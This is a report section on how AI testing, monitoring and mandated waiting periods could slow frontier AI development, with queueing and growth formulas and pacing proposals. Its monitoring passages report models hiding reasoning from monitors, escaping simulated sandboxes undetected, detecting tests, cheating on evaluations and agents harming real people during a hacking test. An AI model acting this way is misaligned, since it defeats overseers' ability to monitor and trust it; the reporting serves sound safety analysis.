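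Shortages of testers also cause long waits even before the testers are fully busy. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and tests vary in length, the average wait before a test starts is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a test, where u is the share of time the testers are busy. If tests average four weeks, the average wait is four weeks when testers are busy half the time and 36 weeks when they are busy 90 percent of the time. The handful of frontier developers can book tests in advance, so their waits should be shorter. But if demand kept growing faster than the number of testers, the wait would lengthen every year, as it did at the FDA between 1960 and 1987.

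Testers can also have accidents that interrupt their work. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and several of its teams worked to improve security, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute resumed most testing around the start of October. It now limits agents' internet access more tightly and monitors tests as they run, so each test takes more work than before.

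Oversight is also moving into development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. Checking an internal model while researchers use it competes more directly with research than checking a finished product does.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers typically monitor an AI agent with a second model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* described ways this monitoring could stop working as models improve. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than expected.

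One of those properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

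AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. It tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without the usual safeguards. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of that model's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

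These results measure models' ability to hide things when told to, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

Whether this trend slows AI development depends on what regulators and developers demand. If they want to keep catching the same share of misbehaviour, they will need more capable monitors, more human reviewers or tighter limits on what agents may do, and this burden will rise with each generation. If they keep spending the same share of compute on monitoring, development will continue at the same pace but the monitors will miss more. For now, development seems more likely to keep its pace, because none of the American state laws in force or about to take effect sets a minimum detection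 rate.

### Whether testing will get cheaper

Testing costs could also fall faster than models improve. The computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell more than twentyfold in about a year, as the previous section described. If half of a developer's chips serve customers and any overhead comes out of research computing, the old classifiers would cause a delay of at most 2.3 months and the new ones under three days.

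The cost of some tests has fallen even faster. For fixed lists of questions, researchers could cut the computing cost by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, mainly by running cheap tests first and expensive ones only on the best models. Savings on agent tests have been smaller so far. The best method cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only tasks of medium difficulty. This drops the hardest tasks, which a regulator looking for dangerous abilities would most want to keep.

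Developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same tests. The EvalEval Coalition argues that sharing each expensive result so it is used just twice would save more than all the compression methods combined. In June 2026 AISI released parts of its testing software for others to use.

AI could also do more of the testers' work. A reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that AI judges could estimate how hard a task is, which would remove the need to pay skilled people to attempt it first. If AI agents could also write and grade the tasks, testing capacity would grow with compute, and a shortage of testers would matter much less.

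Automated tests are useful only if models behave normally during them. In 96 percent of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. AISI also had to build a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests, and revised it several times. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower limits because some cheating may have gone unnoticed. Automation may therefore reduce the work of running a test much faster than the work of checking whether its result can be trusted.

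## AI licences and waiting periods that hold up the next model

One of the bills in Congress would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. A developer waiting for that licence could still use the model inside the company, and if the model is good at research, it could help build the next one while officials decide. A rule holds up the next model only if it also restricts this internal use or stops the next training run.

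Reviews that block a release slow progress more when each product helps make the next one. A drug awaiting approval doesn't help chemists discover another drug, but an AI model can write the code and run the experiments for its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Keeping a new model out of the laboratory therefore slows research as well as delaying a product.

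### Proposed speed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh adds that the testers could block internal training as well as releases, and that a company could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

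Anthropic has adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it immediately. It has also postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He called the 14-day wait an experiment that might grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

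The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options.

| Option | Example of the rule | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Training stops |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | At most 5 percent remains for capability research |
| Lag on research models | Only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | Research continues with weaker help |
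| Risk cap | Each company must keep existential risk below 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors | Work slows or stops when the assessed risk is too high |

The group would start with a pause as a stopgap, then move to either the floors or the lag, and eventually adopt the risk cap, which it thinks is the best option but the hardest to run. Companies would have to publish the safety research so that auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project is really about safety. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would be paying for discoveries its rivals could use.

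The compute floors are a large but constant burden, so they would cause a limited delay as long as compute keeps growing. The AI Futures Project assumes that discoveries from safety research would help capability research as much as another 5 percent of compute. If a developer's effective share of compute for capability research fell from half to a tenth and its compute doubled every six months, its models would arrive at most 14 months late.

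### A steady cycle and an accelerating one

Suppose a developer takes six months to develop each generation of models and has to stop all capability research during each wait. By the blocking-review formula, w/(T + w), a 14-day wait cuts growth by about 7 percent, a 60-day wait by about a quarter and a 90-day wait by about a third.

Now suppose each generation speeds up research by half. The first takes six months, the second four, the third 2.7, and so on. Without waits, the first n generations take

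18 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ) months

The total approaches 18 months but never reaches it, however many generations the developer builds. With a wait of w months after each generation, the total becomes

18 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ) + nw

Total development time stays below 18 months, but total waiting time grows without limit as generations are added. The table shows the month in which each generation becomes available for research.

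| Generation | No wait | 14-day waits | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Third | 12.7 | 14.0 | 18.6 | 21.5 |
| Fifth | 15.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Tenth | 17.7 | 22.3 | 37.4 | 47.3 |

Ten generations take about 18 months without waits, 22 months with 14-day waits and 47 months with 90-day waits. A 14-day wait takes up only 7 percent of the first cycle but three quarters of the tenth, when development takes less than five days. From then on, the wait mostly determines how quickly new generations arrive. A developer can complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait, however good its models become at research.

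Five days is unrealistic for the tenth generation, because a large training run alone takes longer. Anthropic expects that if models could fully improve themselves, available compute would almost entirely determine the pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. If compute kept each cycle from falling below two months, a 14-day wait would never take up more than about a fifth of the cycle.

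### Research that continues with older models

These figures are upper bounds, because both Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's rule let engineers continue research with the previous model during the wait. In the accelerating example, the previous model works two thirds as fast as the new one, so a 14-day wait sets research back by the equivalent of less than five days' work. For later generations, several new models may be waiting at once, and the best one available for research may be two or more generations old.

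With this change, the tenth generation becomes available after about 19 months with 14-day waits, 24 months with 60-day waits and 27 months with 90-day waits. The 90-day waits still add more than nine months, but that is less than a third of the 30 months they add if all work stops.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, studied the same question using the AI Futures Project's more detailed model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In the simple example, the same waits delay the tenth generation by similar amounts, about 140 and 40 days, though the agreement is partly luck because the two models make different assumptions.

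The wait delays research even less at today's pace. If AI help doubles the speed of research, a developer that used no AI during a fourteen-day wait would lose half its normal progress. The wait would therefore set a developer back by at most seven days, or less than 4 percent of a six-month cycle.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag works the same way but lasts much longer. If models improve at a steady pace, a nine-month-old model is always worse than the newest by the same ratio, so the lag is a constant burden. If progress accelerates, the ratio grows and the lag slows research more and more. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, since the rule would have little effect if self-improvement proved weak. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

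### A single pause and the catch-up

Anthropic's six-week delay happens once, unlike a wait after every generation. If a six-week stop shifted everything in the accelerating example, the delay would be a pure level effect, with the tenth and hundredth generations each arriving six weeks late.

Growing compute can shrink the delay further. In Gan's model from the previous section, suppose a developer pauses for δ months, starting in month z, and then puts the same share of its compute into research as before. If it would have reached a milestone in month t₀ without the pause, it now gets there in month t, where

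e^(γt) = e^(γt₀) + e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1)

Here γ is again the growth rate of research capacity. The last term is the capacity the developer gave up by pausing. As capacity grows, the developer replaces the lost amount in less time than it took to lose it.

On Gan's 18-month path, a year's pause at the start delays the first milestones by a year but the last one by only about five months. If the pause starts in month 12, the last milestone arrives about nine months late, because less time remains for catching up. A six-week pause at the start delays the last milestone by about two weeks. Anthropic's delay should set it back less than this, because other research continues while pretraining is on hold.

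Instead of catching up, a developer can follow its original path late with a smaller research share, as in the previous section. Gan calls this a replay. After a year's delay, the share falls from half to an eighth, which frees more than a third of the developer's compute for other work. A government that wanted a one-off delay without any catching up afterwards could require a replay by capping the research share when the pause ended.

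The spare compute could go to safety research. Gan considers a developer that spends a year on safety research and then replays the path with all its spare compute devoted to safety. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 2 percent, or to 8 percent if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than the scenario assumes. Customers get no service until the path ends in month 30, and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these figures only show what the assumptions imply. The 75 percent starting risk is also high. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent, though they ask a somewhat different question.

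Rapid progress after a pause could be dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that AI could advance very fast if an international agreement left a lot of compute unused and then collapsed. In Gan's model, the effect of a pause depends on when it starts. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by about five percentage points, because the developer would wait with a fairly safe model and then spend less time with each dangerous one. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk. The model assumes that the danger of each advance depends only on its size. If an advance of a given size is more dangerous when it happens faster, catching up could cancel the benefit of an early pause.

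### Slow and expanding licences

Companies can plan around a wait of fixed length, but the wait for a licence that depends on a verdict has no natural end. This is why reactor builders feared waiting for an operating licence. Amodei's capability thresholds and the AI Futures Project's risk cap both create open-ended waits. Under a risk cap, the length of the delay depends on how quickly safety research succeeds. In Gan's scenario, a developer falls 12 months behind at the assumed productivity of safety research, 25 months if the research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

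Supporters of a cap can reply that this is its purpose. A fixed wait ends on schedule even if tests have found a serious problem, and it delays a safe model for as long as a dangerous one. The AI Futures Project argues that a cap would reward companies for using safer methods, since a company with convincing evidence of safety could move faster. It also admits that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and that a government could use these subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

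Even a fixed waiting period may be lengthened later. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a minimum of 10 days that could rise to 90, because problems in more capable models may take longer to find. In a steady six-month cycle where all work stops during the wait, that increase would raise the loss of growth from 5 percent to 33 percent. The rule would be a ratchet, but Congress could limit it by writing the maximum into law.

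Much of this wait could overlap with training. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and the waiting period for that copy would run while training continued. Annawang would not block training itself, partly because developers might then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would cover only models that are above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Without these limits, it could spread to thousands of harmless models.

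Legislation may also arrive too late. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that an American rule would take four to six years to become enforceable, even with steady political support. By then the developer in the accelerating example would have finished its tenth generation, even with 90-day waits. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down now with little preparation, although some options might need approval from Congress. The order against Claude Fable 5 took effect within days, but a rule that relies on competent testers takes longer to set up.

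### Rivals abroad and at home

A company that waits alone may fall behind. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This may be why Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one he wants Congress to impose on everyone. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a company serious about slowing self-improvement would stop using its own top-ranked model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard does not want a slowdown himself. Such a ban would narrow the gap between companies, but it would stop progress at the frontier only until another company took the lead, and the ban would then have to apply to that company.

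An American law would bind American companies equally but not Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers gain a lot from American work, by training on the outputs of American models and using American discoveries. They would gain less and less this way as they approached a leader that had stopped.

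Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses this as a formula. Suppose the follower's own research advances at speed a, and copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up in

(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months

If copying provides 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, so a six-month lead lasts a year. If the follower relies entirely on its own research, the same lead lasts six months. Any estimate of how long the American lead would last therefore depends on a guess about how much Chinese progress comes from copying.

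On these estimates, a wait would use up only part of the American lead. Gould and Bostock calculated that 60-day waits would cause a delay of 126 days, or about four months, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Domestic limits would also slow China somewhat by giving its developers less to copy. And American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so going at full speed might give China better models.

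The danger is greater if the rival is also careless. In Gan's simulations, when both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80 percent. The two American rules that slow development most at high capability raise that chance, to 87 percent for a lag on research models and 97 percent for a risk cap, because the rival catches up just when models are most dangerous. Compute floors, which spread the delay more evenly, lower it to 41 percent. These results assume that the danger ends when either country finishes. If the rival's program remains dangerous until it also finishes, the best compute floors leave the risk at 86 percent.

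An agreement between the two countries would remove much of the problem. If both paused for a year and continued their safety research, the simulated risk would fall to 27 percent, and a three-year pause would lower it to about 2 percent. But compute would keep growing, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that broke the agreement could advance. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. After two years it would need less than six, so inspectors would have to work harder every year to catch a violation in time. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth to the two governments. That date depends heavily on assumed costs and benefits, and halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 32.

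### When slowing down is the purpose

The rules that governed drugs, reactors and factories slowed innovation as a side effect of protecting people, whereas Amodei wants to slow AI development deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety work needs time to catch up with AI that increasingly builds its own successors, and that gaining a year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of this argument would count a growth-rate effect as a benefit and a rule with only a small level effect as a failure.

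He distinguishes this from stopping, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine. In the accelerating example, ten 60-day waits with all work stopped lengthen the time to the tenth generation from 18 months to 37, which is still less than the five years the developer would have needed at its original six-month pace.

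Amodei's proposal may be too weak for its purpose. Gould and Bostock conclude that it would not provide the extra year or two, and that 14-day waits would gain little more than a month. Gaining a year from waits alone would require longer ones, or a ban on using any recent model for research. Mowshowitz supports the proposed laws as a minimum but calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that the company's call for a global way to slow AI is genuine. Anthropic made a real sacrifice by postponing a training run, which counts against this view, but it can end its voluntary delays whenever it likes.

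The timing of the extra time also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather gain a month late in the process, when capable models could help with safety research, than a month now. Compute floors add most of their delay early. A waiting period or a lag adds more delay as progress accelerates, which suits this aim, but that is also when a foreign rival can catch up.

Extra time reduces the risk only if people use it well. Gan calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, compute floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points and a lag on research models would raise it by about 17, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. A delay also postpones whatever good the models would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.
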